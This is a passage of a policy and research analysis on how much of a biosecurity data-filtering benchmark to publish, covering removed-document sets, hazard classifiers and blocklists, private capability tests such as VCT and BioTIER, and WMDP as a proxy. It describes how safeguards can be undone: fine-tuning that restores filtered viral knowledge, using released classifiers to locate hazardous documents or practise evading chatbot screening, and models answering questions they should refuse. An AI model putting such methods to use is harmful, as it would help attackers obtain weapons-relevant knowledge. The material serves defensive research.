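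A removed set costs far less to rebuild. The *Deep Ignorance* filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $8,600 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Rebuilding the strong filter's removed set would cost even less because the blocklist stage needs only ordinary processors.

These lower figures assume that the attacker already has the filter, and most of the expert judgement in that filter came from the forget corpus. An organiser who publishes the pool and a working filter but withholds the removed set delays a well-equipped attacker by a day or two. If the organiser also withholds the forget corpus and the filter, the attacker has to find another source of expert judgement.

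Published instructions can also make a curated corpus easy to rebuild. Li and colleagues built WMDP's cybersecurity forget corpus, which has about 1,000 entries, by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for keywords. A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about offensive methods, and they kept those that scored at least 9. They published both the search terms and the instructions to the model, so anyone can repeat the process, probably with better results now that language models have improved. They did not publish the equivalent list of terms for biology. A methods section can be an information hazard even when the dataset it describes is private, so organisers should review the two together.

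### Removing a whole category

An organiser can avoid judging individual documents by removing a category that anyone can recognise. The training data for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans. Comparing a corpus filtered this way with the original reveals little, because public databases already record which hosts a virus infects. The organiser could publish the filtered corpus and the rule without revealing which sequences any expert considers most dangerous.

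Keeping the exact set of removed documents secret may still offer only weak protection, because related material may be enough to restore the capability. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on a small set of related viruses, and the model rapidly generalised to what the developers had left out. The researchers also found that in some cases the filtering had never fully removed the knowledge.

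The result may not carry over to language models. Related viruses share much of their genetic sequence, so a model can infer a lot about one from another, whereas a fact about a laboratory method may appear in only a few documents. *Deep Ignorance* also found its text models resistant to much longer fine-tuning on closely related papers. A category rule would make a poor contest in any case, because it leaves entrants little to decide. For a language model, the equivalent rule would remove all of virology, including material on vaccines and treatment.

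### Ways to publish less

The simplest remedy is to publish counts instead of documents. O'Brien and colleagues report how many documents each filter removed from each source in the final mixture, and print two examples per source. This information was enough to show that most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a collection of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless. But an entrant who learns only that a filter wrongly removed 30 million documents cannot tell which ones they were, and may not know how to improve the filter.

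Exact counts can also reveal individual labels. If the organiser tells entrants how many hazardous documents their filters caught, an entrant could submit two lists that differ by one document and see from the change in the count whether that document was hazardous. Rounding the counts to the nearest thousand would stop this, but an entrant could still test a whole website or journal at once, so the organiser also has to limit the number of submissions.

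Another remedy is to hide the hazardous documents among harmless ones. Suppose future filters remove exactly the hazardous 1% of the pool. If the organiser also deletes a random 9% of the harmless documents from the published keep-list, only about 10% of the missing documents are hazardous. The organiser must delete the same harmless documents from every list. With a new random 9% for each entry, few harmless documents would be missing from all of three lists, and 93% of the documents missing from all three would be hazardous.

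Random deletions are easy to spot, however, because most web pages have nothing to do with biology. Convincing deletions would have to remove biology papers, and a model trained without those papers would lose knowledge that the benchmark is meant to preserve. The organiser can avoid this loss by training on the true keep-list and publishing only the shortened one. But outsiders could then not reproduce the published scores exactly, and the attacker would still have a list with ten times the pool's concentration of hazardous documents.

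The organiser could also accept code instead of lists. Entrants would submit a filter, the organiser would run it on the pool and train the model, and nobody outside would see a keep-list. This protects the removed set only while the code stays private. If the winner publishes the filter, anyone with the pool can run it and recover what it removed, probably for a few thousand dollars. The organiser therefore has to decide before the first submission whether entrants may publish their filters.

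## Releasing trained hazard classifiers and blocklists

Releasing a filter reveals more than releasing the documents it removed from one dataset, because anyone who has the filter can run it on other collections of text. How much that helps an attacker depends on how the filter works and what it was built from.

### How a hazard classifier works

To build their blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget corpus to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, and prompted it to list scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They then used the model to check whether each term by itself was relevant to biological risk. To exclude terms common across biology, they kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the forget corpus. This left 6,178 terms.

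The blocklist flagged 98% of the documents with proxy knowledge in two test sets (its recall). Its precision, the share of flagged documents that contained such knowledge, was 58% on material from WMDP and 44% once the researchers added web pages. Precision on the real pool is probably much lower, because more than a third of the test documents contained proxy knowledge. The researchers used Llama to check about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged, and by their counts it found proxy knowledge in only 11% of them. If those pages were typical, about nine in ten of the documents that the blocklist flags are harmless.

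The second stage has to pick out the other tenth. It uses ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but does not generate it. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents, of which 67,517 contained proxy knowledge. The model gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its parameters to bring that score closer to the correct label. Scientific papers made up less than a quarter of the hazardous examples. Most of the others were the same papers rewritten by a language model as lecture transcripts, exams or articles, because a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same knowledge in another form.

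The classifier scores a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk exceeds the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the strict threshold at 0.0105, which is about a 1% estimated chance that a chunk contains proxy knowledge. They chose this value because it removed about 5% of the final training mixture. A threshold of 0.5 removed 2%.

The paper prints a random sample of 100 blocklist terms, most of them ordinary vocabulary from virology, immunology and laboratory work. O'Brien and colleagues published their models in a Hugging Face collection that lists neither the full blocklist nor the classifier. The code is in a separate GitHub repository, which an organiser should also check before treating either as private.

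Withholding the classifiers and blocklists would protect little in this case. In a blog post about the project, O'Brien and colleagues explain that they could be relatively transparent because the knowledge they filtered was only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Most of the expert labels are also public. By the paper's compute figures, preparing the training data and training the classifier took about 2.4 times as many operations as running it over the corpus. At the same efficiency, this work would cost about $20,000. A classifier trained on private labels would be much harder to replace.

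### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., August 2025) tested a wider range of methods, comparing five kinds of classifier for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each kind has a component that could be hazardous to release.

| Method | How it scores a document | Possibly hazardous ingredient |
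|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled examples | The harmful examples |
| Prompted classifier | A large language model compares the document with a written policy | The policy, if it is detailed |
| Holdout loss | A model specialised in harmful text and an ordinary model both try to predict the document | The specialised model |
| FastText | A very small model adds up what it has learned about pairs of adjacent words | The word pairs with the highest weights |
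| Named entities | A program measures how densely listed names occur | The list |

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they made their own. They asked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse harmful requests to answer WMDP questions, and used the answers as harmful examples. For harmless examples, the ordinary version answered general chemistry and biology questions. The researchers compared classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

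F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The prompted classifier scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. But the prompted classifier ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to use on the whole corpus. Chen and colleagues therefore used the fine-tuned classifier for the main pass and tested the prompted one as an additional step. A model trained on data filtered in these two steps scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect this happened because real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

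The fine-tuned classifier worked better alone, lowering accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. Ranking filters in a contest by their F1 on synthetic documents could evidently put a less effective filter first.

The experiment also had two by-products that could be more hazardous than the classifier. One is the set of synthetic harmful documents, which are new text, whereas hazard labels on web pages point to text that is already public. The danger here is limited because WMDP's questions cover only proxy knowledge, but the same procedure with truly hazardous questions would produce direct answers that had never been on the web.

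The other is the specialised model in the holdout-loss method, which Chen and colleagues call a canary model. In one version, they trained it on harmful documents so that it would predict such text better than an ordinary model. The method labels a document harmful if the canary model predicts it much more accurately than the ordinary model does. A language model that predicts harmful text well can also write it, so a thief would probably prefer the canary model to the finished classifier.

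Chen and colleagues announced no release of their synthetic harmful documents or canary models. But entrants in an open contest might create both on their own computers. The organiser should set rules for storing and deleting the synthetic documents, and could ban canary models. Entrants would probably lose little from a ban, since the holdout-loss method, which uses canary models, scored below the fine-tuned classifier, although that comparison also used synthetic documents.

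### What a released filter could reveal

Anyone who has a hazard classifier can use it to rank documents. O'Brien and colleagues did this to choose documents that the filter had removed for use in their fine-tuning attack, but they did not compare the results with those from a random selection of removed documents. Their experiment therefore shows that ranking is easy, but not how much it strengthens the attack. The ranking's value to a human reader is also untested. The score measures the classifier's confidence that a document belongs to the category, so a harmless review article may outrank a dangerous page of methods.

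Defenders may need the same ranking. *DETER* (2026) describes a defence that trains a model against text on an unwanted subject, in this case medicine, while the model learns normally from everything else. The researchers used a classifier to exclude 20% of a web corpus from normal training, then used the highest-scoring quarter of the excluded text for the defence. In the same experiments, a model protected only by filtering needed 100,000 tokens of biomedical text, or about 16 papers of the length found in WMDP's corpus, to match the unfiltered model's prediction error. If hazardous knowledge were as easy to restore, an attacker could collect enough text by hand and would hardly need a classifier. But the *Deep Ignorance* models were much more resistant, which suggests that specific facts are harder to restore than general familiarity with a subject.

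A released filter may also reveal something about its training data. A blocklist certainly does, because anyone can read it. A biologist would learn very little from the *Deep Ignorance* sample, but a list like Anthropic's, which names things that warrant extra caution, would be an attention hazard. A FastText classifier is nearly as readable, since anyone with a copy can look up which word pairs raise the score. It is harder to learn anything from the parameters of a larger classifier. Researchers have recovered passages of training text from language models that generate text, and can sometimes tell whether a given document was in a classifier's training set. It is still conjecture that someone could recover useful hazardous text from a classifier that outputs only a score.

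Finally, an author could use a released classifier to test whether a text would pass the filter. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) provides some evidence that such access exposes weaknesses. It reports that government testers with access to the company's classifiers found flaws, which the company used to strengthen them. Those classifiers screen conversations with a chatbot, where evading the filter benefits the user immediately. Someone who wanted to get past a pretraining filter would already have the hazardous text, and would have to publish it and wait for a developer to train on it. The risk therefore seems small, unless the developer uses a similar classifier to screen conversations. Anthropic's fine-tuned classifier comes from the same line of work as the ones that screen its chatbot's conversations, so publishing it might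 let people practise evading the live system.

### Building a classifier without sharing the secrets

One way to prevent a classifier from revealing hazardous training data is to train it without such data. Anthropic did something close to this with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency could not share classified information, and Anthropic wanted to keep its users' conversations private.

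Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment. A year of testing let the agency list signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The partners based the classifier on this list and tested it with more than 300 synthetic prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency then checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly.

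Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. If missed prompts were the only errors, these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning and roughly 80 were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 cases, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.7% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, filtering a pool of 410 million documents would wrongly remove about 15 million. An organiser who adapted the classifier to filter documents would need a far larger test.

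This division of labour would suit a filtering benchmark. A government laboratory could supply general indicators and correct the classifier's judgements on synthetic documents, without giving the organiser any secret papers. The indicators would still need protection, because they reveal weapons experts' concerns. Entrants would also have to trust corrections they could not check.

### The case for release

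Small developers may not have experts to label training examples for a classifier, so without a public one they would probably filter nothing. O'Brien and colleagues note that large companies have little incentive to reveal how they prepare their training data, because they want to protect a competitive advantage and fear copyright lawsuits. There is at least some demand for filtered or labelled data. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Is there a safe version of the common crawl?*, a user asks for a copy of the best-known public web archive with the dangerous parts removed or labelled.

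In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien writes that his team's results and Anthropic's are hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI, and he calls for more public and fully transparent research. A shared classifier would also help researchers by letting them rule out differences between classifiers as a possible cause of such disagreements.

Releasing a classifier improves safety less if the developers who adopt it make weak models, because an attacker may be able to download a stronger unfiltered model instead. Release would help most if it reached developers whose open-weight models are among the best available and who have no filter of their own, but there are probably few of them.

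Some developers have already published classifiers for less dangerous material. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open language model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages. The developers removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language and published the trained classifiers "for full transparency". The decision to publish was easy because people can already find toxic text online without a classifier.

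A closer precedent is *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), which released a classifier trained partly on real software vulnerabilities and attack code from public sources. To limit misuse, the system is designed only to classify, with a fixed output format and settings that discourage free writing. These precautions are weak in an open release because anyone who downloads the model can change the settings. They address the risk that the model will write attacks, but not the risk that someone will use its labels to find them. An organiser can avoid the first risk by choosing a model like ModernBERT, which cannot write text.

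### Ways to release less

An organiser could publish the code and withhold the trained parameters. For example, the code for *LittleCurriculum Filter*, a harmless filter that selects text for primary-school children, needs two word-level data files and two trained classifiers, which its makers also published. With the code alone, a reader could check the design but not run the full filter. Someone with labelled documents could train a replacement, although it would classify some documents differently. Withholding the parameters therefore protects very little if the labels are public, and if the labels are private, outsiders can't reproduce the results.

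Another option is to release a plain-language policy describing what to remove. The policy could follow the release plan of *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether language models reveal hazardous biomedical information. That plan makes the scoring rules, annotation instructions and analysis code public but replaces sensitive procedural details with placeholders. A policy is easy to criticise and improve, but two teams that gave the same policy to different language models would remove different documents, and nobody could repeat the work exactly after a company retired its model. Applying a policy with a 70-billion-parameter model to the 500 billion tokens of the *Deep Ignorance* pool would also take about 7 × 10²² operations, more than twice as many as training one of the project's models took. Anthropic's failure with its prompted classifier is a further reason for caution.

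The organiser could instead keep the classifier on a server and let entrants request a limited number of scores. But an honest entrant needs far more scores than an attacker. At 1,000 documents a day, an entrant would need 94 years to score the 34.5 million pretraining documents that the blocklist flagged, while an attacker could check a set of papers the size of WMDP's forget corpus in 25 days. A generous limit would let someone train an imitation of the classifier on its scores. *KYS-Modernbert-Quality-Scorer*, for example, is a small model trained to copy Claude Haiku 4.5's judgements of document quality, and is cheap enough to score 100 million documents. Published results would also depend on the organiser keeping the server running and the classifier unchanged.

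Releasing a deliberately weaker classifier is the most promising compromise. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist worked well by itself, even though most of what it removed was probably harmless. Because it had little effect on general ability, O'Brien and colleagues concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. A small developer could therefore use a crude filter without losing much general ability, while an attacker who used it to find hazardous documents would probably get mostly harmless ones. The attacker could sort those documents further with a good language model, so the crude filter would only slow the search.

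Entrants could exactly reproduce a baseline made with the weaker classifier, but not any result that depended on the organiser's better one. It is unclear how much weaker the public version could be, since *DETER* did not systematically vary its classifier's quality. *DETER* also used one classifier both to select training data and to define some of the test data, and warns that the two may share blind spots. An organiser who used a private classifier both to label the pool and to judge entries would have the same problem, and should have experts check a random sample of documents, including some that the classifier passed.

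## Releasing detailed capability tests and their results

The organiser also has to decide how much of the capability test to publish along with the models' scores.

### What each part of a test reveals

An attacker can learn from a test's list of topics which subjects experts consider important. For example, SecureBio's public description of its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test names the kinds of pathogen that an expert panel considered especially concerning for misuse. An attacker probably gains little from this, because governments also publish lists of dangerous pathogens. A list of laboratory steps would be more useful to an attacker if only specialists knew that those steps were difficult.

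A benchmark's questions show where people get stuck, even without the answers. If a question describes a failed experiment in detail, a reader learns that the failure happens and what it looks like. Withholding the answers also protects less than it used to, because an attacker can often get the right answers by asking a current AI model.

A scoring guide for written answers makes sense without the questions, so it is more dangerous to publish than a multiple-choice answer key, which is only a list of letters. SecureBio's World Class Biology test has 96 questions with free-form answers, and its guide states what a correct answer must and must not contain. An attacker could use a similar guide on a hazardous subject as instructions that also point out common mistakes.

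*Hashmarks* (2023) warns that publishing the answers to a test on bioterrorism would amount to publishing a compendium on the subject. It proposes replacing each answer with its hash, so that people can check a model's answer without seeing the correct one. Hashing leaves the questions public, and it protects short answers poorly, since an attacker can find the answer to a four-option question in at most four guesses.

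Published scores can help an attacker choose a model. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) tested whether 52 models refuse dangerous biology questions and reported the results by model name. The least cautious model answered 379 of the 398 questions it should have refused. An attacker gains little from knowing which model that was, because every open-weight model in the comparison refused fewer than half of the questions. However, the paper withheld the name of one topic on which most of the models answered every question. Naming it could have led an attacker to a gap that developers had not yet closed.

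An organiser can apply the same distinction to a filtering benchmark. The overall scores would mostly identify models that lack the hazardous knowledge, which attackers least want. A breakdown by topic is more sensitive, because it would show what the winning filter failed to remove. The breakdown would also stay accurate for as long as people could download the model. When Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models in July 2026, the refusal rates of three had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points within weeks. However, a developer cannot update a copy that someone has already downloaded.

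### Fact recall and laboratory troubleshooting

The answer to a fact-recall question is already in a textbook or paper, so publishing it adds little to what an attacker can find. Such questions are also a weak test of whether a model could help someone in a laboratory. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, compare many of WMDP's questions to a science quiz.

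Some tests use altered protocols. For BioLP-bench, according to a developer's description quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the test's makers put a single serious mistake into a laboratory protocol and asked the model to find it. If the original protocol is public, the answer key reveals almost nothing. But Ho and Berg doubt that the artificial errors in a similar test, ProtocolQA, resemble real ones. They also point out that an attacker could simply use the correct protocol. Having the correct protocol in public therefore makes the answer key safe to publish, but it also makes the test uninformative.

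Troubleshooting questions are about why an experiment failed and what to do next. Scientists usually learn this from experience, and much of it never appears in print. A novice with a good protocol may still fail without this knowledge, so testing for it is a better measure of danger. The answer key is also more hazardous, because the experts who write it may be recording the knowledge for the first time.

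Test makers are moving further towards realistic tasks. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's shift from asking "does the model know biology" to asking whether the model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out three biology tasks with software tools, and tested one harmless task in a laboratory. The model wrote instructions for a robot that assembles DNA, and all three attempts produced the correct sequence. A person helped by passing error messages back to the model, and the DNA came from a standard kit.

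Even so, a model with a high score may not help people succeed in the laboratory. By the summer of 2025, leading models outscored expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions, yet most novices with AI failed in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Ho and Berg conclude that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. This makes benchmarks well suited to testing filtering, which is meant to produce low scores, provided that the unfiltered model scores well enough for a drop to be visible.

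### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues introduced in April 2025. Its developer, SecureBio, says it has 322 questions on practical laboratory virology, some with images. The questions, supplied by dozens of expert virologists, cover methods with both beneficial and harmful uses but leave out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. According to Ho and Berg, they were meant to be relevant to practical work and impossible to answer from the internet.

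In the recommended format, the model has to identify all the correct statements in a list. In an easier version, it has to give a single correct answer.

| Who took the test | One correct answer | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | not reported | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | 59% | 35% |
| OpenAI o3 | 59% | 44% |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | not reported | 52.0% |

The experts could use the internet and answered only questions in their own sub-fields. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored all of them, and GPT-5.5 later did too. SecureBio posts newer models' scores on a public dashboard.

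The scores for o1 and o3 show why the organiser should publish the answer format even if the questions stay private. OpenAI's report on o3 used the easier format and found no difference between the two models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that scores on the easier format had reached their ceiling, since SecureBio later found a nine-point gap with the harder one. OpenAI had also used an early, slightly different set of questions. Outsiders could notice the problem only because OpenAI had stated which format it used.

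VCT's questions are private, but several organisations have handled them. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, sorts its biology tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use capabilities and private tests of high-risk capabilities. It places VCT in the middle group and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test in the most sensitive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all included versions of VCT in their model reports in spring 2025. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI instead gave SecureBio about a week's access to two unreleased versions of the model. An organisation that receives a copy of a private test becomes responsible for protecting it.

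For many filtering benchmarks, that duty would bring no benefit. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model did only modestly better than guessing on much easier proxy questions, so it would probably get almost nothing right on VCT in the recommended format. Suppose it scored 2% and a filtered model scored 1%. The gap would be about three of the 322 questions, which could easily be luck. An organiser who trains models of that size should use an easier test, which will usually also be less hazardous.

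### Tests that are partly public

Three tests from 2026 drew the line between public and private in different places.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 tasks based on published research and 46 fictional requests that conceal a hazard. It includes one public example of each and keeps the full set under restricted access, citing accepted practice in biosecurity research. Publishing the full set would also release dangerous requests that can get past a filter, because the hazard in the fictional requests is in the attached data and not in the wording. The AI systems in the study refused between 1% and 62% of the fictional requests. This design does make individual examples easier to publish safely, because a prompt without its data file resembles ordinary laboratory work.

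*BioTIER* sorts biology into material that developers should remove from training data and refuse to discuss, material for verified scientists, and material for everyone. Marshall and colleagues made the topics public because they want developers to converge on a shared definition of dangerous content, but they kept most of the prompts private. The 542 prompts are needed only for testing, so organisations have to request them, and those requesting the study's data must have a record in AI safety research. A developer with the prompts could train a model on them, so Marshall and colleagues also kept a separate set that nobody else has. A model that does much better on the shared prompts than on the separate set has probably seen the shared ones in training.

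*ABC-Bench* withholds the prompt for only one of its three tasks, which concerns evading the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the benchmark carries an attention hazard, but argue that the benefits of safety testing outweigh it, partly because the tasks test capabilities that the public literature already documents. That reason does not apply to the withheld task, because they say elsewhere in the paper that no published protocol for it exists, so omitting the prompt was sensible.

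The paper still gives each model's score and refusal rate on that task. Experts averaged 0.22 out of 1, and the best model scored 0.78. An attacker can use the table to see which capable models will help, and that information may be more useful to them than the prompt. Most readers would have lost little if the paper had left the model names out of those results, although this would also have taken some public pressure off the models' developers.

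### Publishing results without the test

Government institutes have sometimes withheld the names of the models they tested. The UK AI Security Institute tested five language models in May 2024, and RAND's analyses together covered more than 30. Ho and Berg report that two of these evaluations did not disclose which models they had tested. Withholding names would be hard for a benchmark that ranks filters, since entrants need to know which filter won. Its organizers could instead publish only overall scores and privately give each entrant the breakdown by topic for its own filter.

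An evaluator can also publish a model's answer with the hazardous parts removed. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio prints a reply in which the model refuses a request but then gives correct answers. SecureBio replaced the purpose of the request and the answers with bracketed descriptions, so readers can see how the refusal failed without learning what the model revealed.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned this kind of compromise into a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the origin of the answer key, the conditions under which the model took the test, and the scores of human experts. A developer may omit a sensitive detail without penalty if it shows the detail to an independent body,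 such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that body's statement about it.

STREAM also asks for at least one sample question and answer from each test. The developer may redact major parts if a reader can still judge how complex the task is. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues remove the pathogen and the method but state how many steps they cut from the answer, roughly how many words they contained, and where the question ranks in difficulty.

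Reed and colleagues examined three leading model reports from spring 2025, and none included a sample question. The reports came out before the STREAM standard, which Reed and colleagues helped write. They argue that a developer can publish a single example and still keep many of the benefits of a private test.

Reflection AI's report on its model Beam shows how much a developer can disclose without publishing the questions. It states that each model was run on every automated test in full three times, that no tools were allowed for the knowledge questions, and that replies were limited to 65,536 tokens each. The company left some indicators out of the scoring guide for its novice trial. STREAM does not formally cover trials with people, but its rule could be applied here by having an outside body examine those indicators and state whether they were sound.

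Publishing a conclusion without the test details still reveals information. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Governments need that warning, but it could also give a thief a reason to steal the model.

### Checking a private test from outside

Private tests require outsiders to trust whoever runs them. Ho and Berg raise this objection about AI developers, who may have an incentive to test too little or to report too little of what they find. They suspect that developers also withhold details that would help no attacker. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, for instance, the group with only internet access averaged 25%, and the company's threshold for significant additional risk appeared to be a fivefold improvement. That would be a score of 125%, which is possible only if scores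 can exceed 100%, and the system card did not give the range of possible scores.

Confidential review addresses much of the objection, because a few experts can examine the questions and publish their verdict. Their verdict is more credible if they are independent of the organiser and the entrants, but full independence is often lacking in this small field. Marshall and colleagues disclose that several AI firms helped fund *BioTIER*, though they add that the funders had no say in its prompts or methods.

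Sample questions let everyone else judge the style and difficulty of the test. They can mislead if the organiser picks the best ones, so a reviewer should draw them at random before anyone removes hazardous details.

The organiser can also publish error rates. If outside experts' answers to 60 randomly chosen questions all matched the answer key, the organiser could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the key's answers were wrong. For written answers, the organiser can report how often graders agree. The three AI models that graded replies for *BioTIER* all agreed about 96% of the time.

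These measures check the test, but someone could still misreport a score. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a possible remedy, a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof. A developer could use it to show that a particular private model got a stated result on a stated test, without revealing the model's parameters. The method still takes a lot of computation for large biological models, and it cannot prove that a model lacks hazardous capabilities. The organiser of a filtering benchmark would usually run the test, and so would have to supply the proof to the entrants.

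## Using proxy knowledge in place of hazardous knowledge

An organiser can avoid most of the difficulties of a private test by asking about less hazardous knowledge instead. The questions can then be public, and anyone can check the scores. But the organiser needs a reason to believe that a filter which removes the safer knowledge would also remove the hazardous knowledge, and so far there is little evidence for this.

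### How WMDP's makers chose the questions

WMDP is the best-known test of this kind. It has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 are about biology, 1,987 about cybersecurity and 408 about chemistry. Li and colleagues divide knowledge in these fields into three levels. A model should keep general knowledge, such as the content of an introductory biology course. It should lack the most dangerous knowledge, such as complete instructions for a weapon, but a public test of that would be hazardous. WMDP covers the level in between, and its questions relate to the hazardous knowledge in one of three ways.

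- A precursor is something a person would learn on the way to the hazardous knowledge. Published research on enhancing pathogens, for example, is a precursor to developing new ones.
- A neighbour is close to the hazardous knowledge in subject. Some topics in chemistry include both harmless and very dangerous questions, so the writers stayed just on the safe side of the boundary.
- A component is one part of a larger whole. A cyberweapon has several parts, and someone who understands one of them cannot necessarily build the weapon.

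Academics and technical consultants first described the stages an attacker would go through, then wrote questions that the attacker might face at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question. The screening for sensitive information had three steps:

1. Experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, each using their own view of the risks, and the team immediately dropped it.
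2. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts in the field examined every question in those two parts.
3. Outside lawyers helped to check the whole set against US export controls.

Letting one expert veto a question is sensible because the writers can replace it, though a veto can do a lot of damage when several groups are deciding whether to release something useful. The extra check in the second step left out cybersecurity, a choice made in 2024, when language models were much worse at hacking. An organiser who repeats the process now should probably apply that check to all three fields.

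Strict screening also makes the proxy less informative because it removes the questions that most resemble the hazard. Li and colleagues add that they could not publicly list every area of biology with dangerous uses. A filter could miss one of the unlisted areas entirely without affecting its WMDP score.

### Whether the hazard disappears with the proxy

Every proxy test depends on the assumption that a method which removes the proxy knowledge also removes the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They applied their own unlearning method, RMU, to Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. RMU retrains a model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity. Unlearning lowered the model's score on the public biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. Li and colleagues give the scores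 on the withheld questions only in a chart, and describe them as similar to the public scores both before and after unlearning.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one method, which was unlearning rather than filtering. With 122 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the model could have kept noticeably more of the hazardous knowledge than of the proxy knowledge.

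RMU was also unselective. It lowered the model's score on ordinary virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. A method that removes nearly all virology knowledge will remove both the proxy and the hazardous knowledge. Filters are supposed to be more selective, so they could remove one without the other.

The proxy also has to come from the same field as the hazardous knowledge. When Li and colleagues applied RMU only to biology and cybersecurity, Zephyr's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%.

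A filter tuned to the proxy can miss the hazard. An entrant who has the public questions could delete only the pages that answer them, which would lower the score but leave the hazardous documents in the pool. Something similar can happen unintentionally. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter largely from WMDP's biology papers, which they describe as the distribution the test questions came from, so the fall in the score depends partly on how well the filter recognises text like those papers. An organiser can prevent this by writing the test from papers that no entrant has received.

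Even if a filter removes both the proxy knowledge and the hazardous knowledge, a capable model may recover the hazardous knowledge from what remains. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, raise the possibility that sufficiently large models could learn a dangerous skill from a few documents that the filter misses, or from a few examples supplied with the question. Their models were too small to test this. A multiple-choice test of facts might not detect such a skill, since a model could fail to recall a fact and still be able to work out a method. A proxy that worked for a 7-billion-parameter model in 2024 therefore needs to be tested again on larger models.

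Much of the proxy knowledge has legitimate uses, so the ideal filter would remove the hazardous documents and leave the proxy knowledge in place. A model trained on the filtered data would still score high on WMDP, and the benchmark would rank this filter below one that deleted most of virology. An organiser who uses WMDP should therefore tell entrants to remove the proxy knowledge itself.

### Right answers without the questions

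WMDP is also a flawed measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the biology part, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their unfiltered model scored 52.8%, not much better than this rule, and the model trained with their strong filter scored 39.9%, worse than the rule.

They then gave three language models the four options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on the same 405 questions, almost a third of the 1,273. Memorisation is unlikely to be the main explanation, because one model's training data reportedly ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

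O'Brien and colleagues made two corrected versions. The robust version leaves out the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. The verified cloze version scores each answer separately by the probability the model assigns to it as a continuation of the question, adjusted for the answer's length. The highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. This method cannot work for questions with options such as "all of the above", so the researchers removed 197 such questions and kept 1,076.

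The table gives biology scores for the unfiltered model and two filtered ones. The weak and strong filters differ only on the final training mixture, where the weak filter removed less because it used the classifier as well as the blocklist.

| Filter | All 1,273 questions | The 405 left out | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
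| Strong | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

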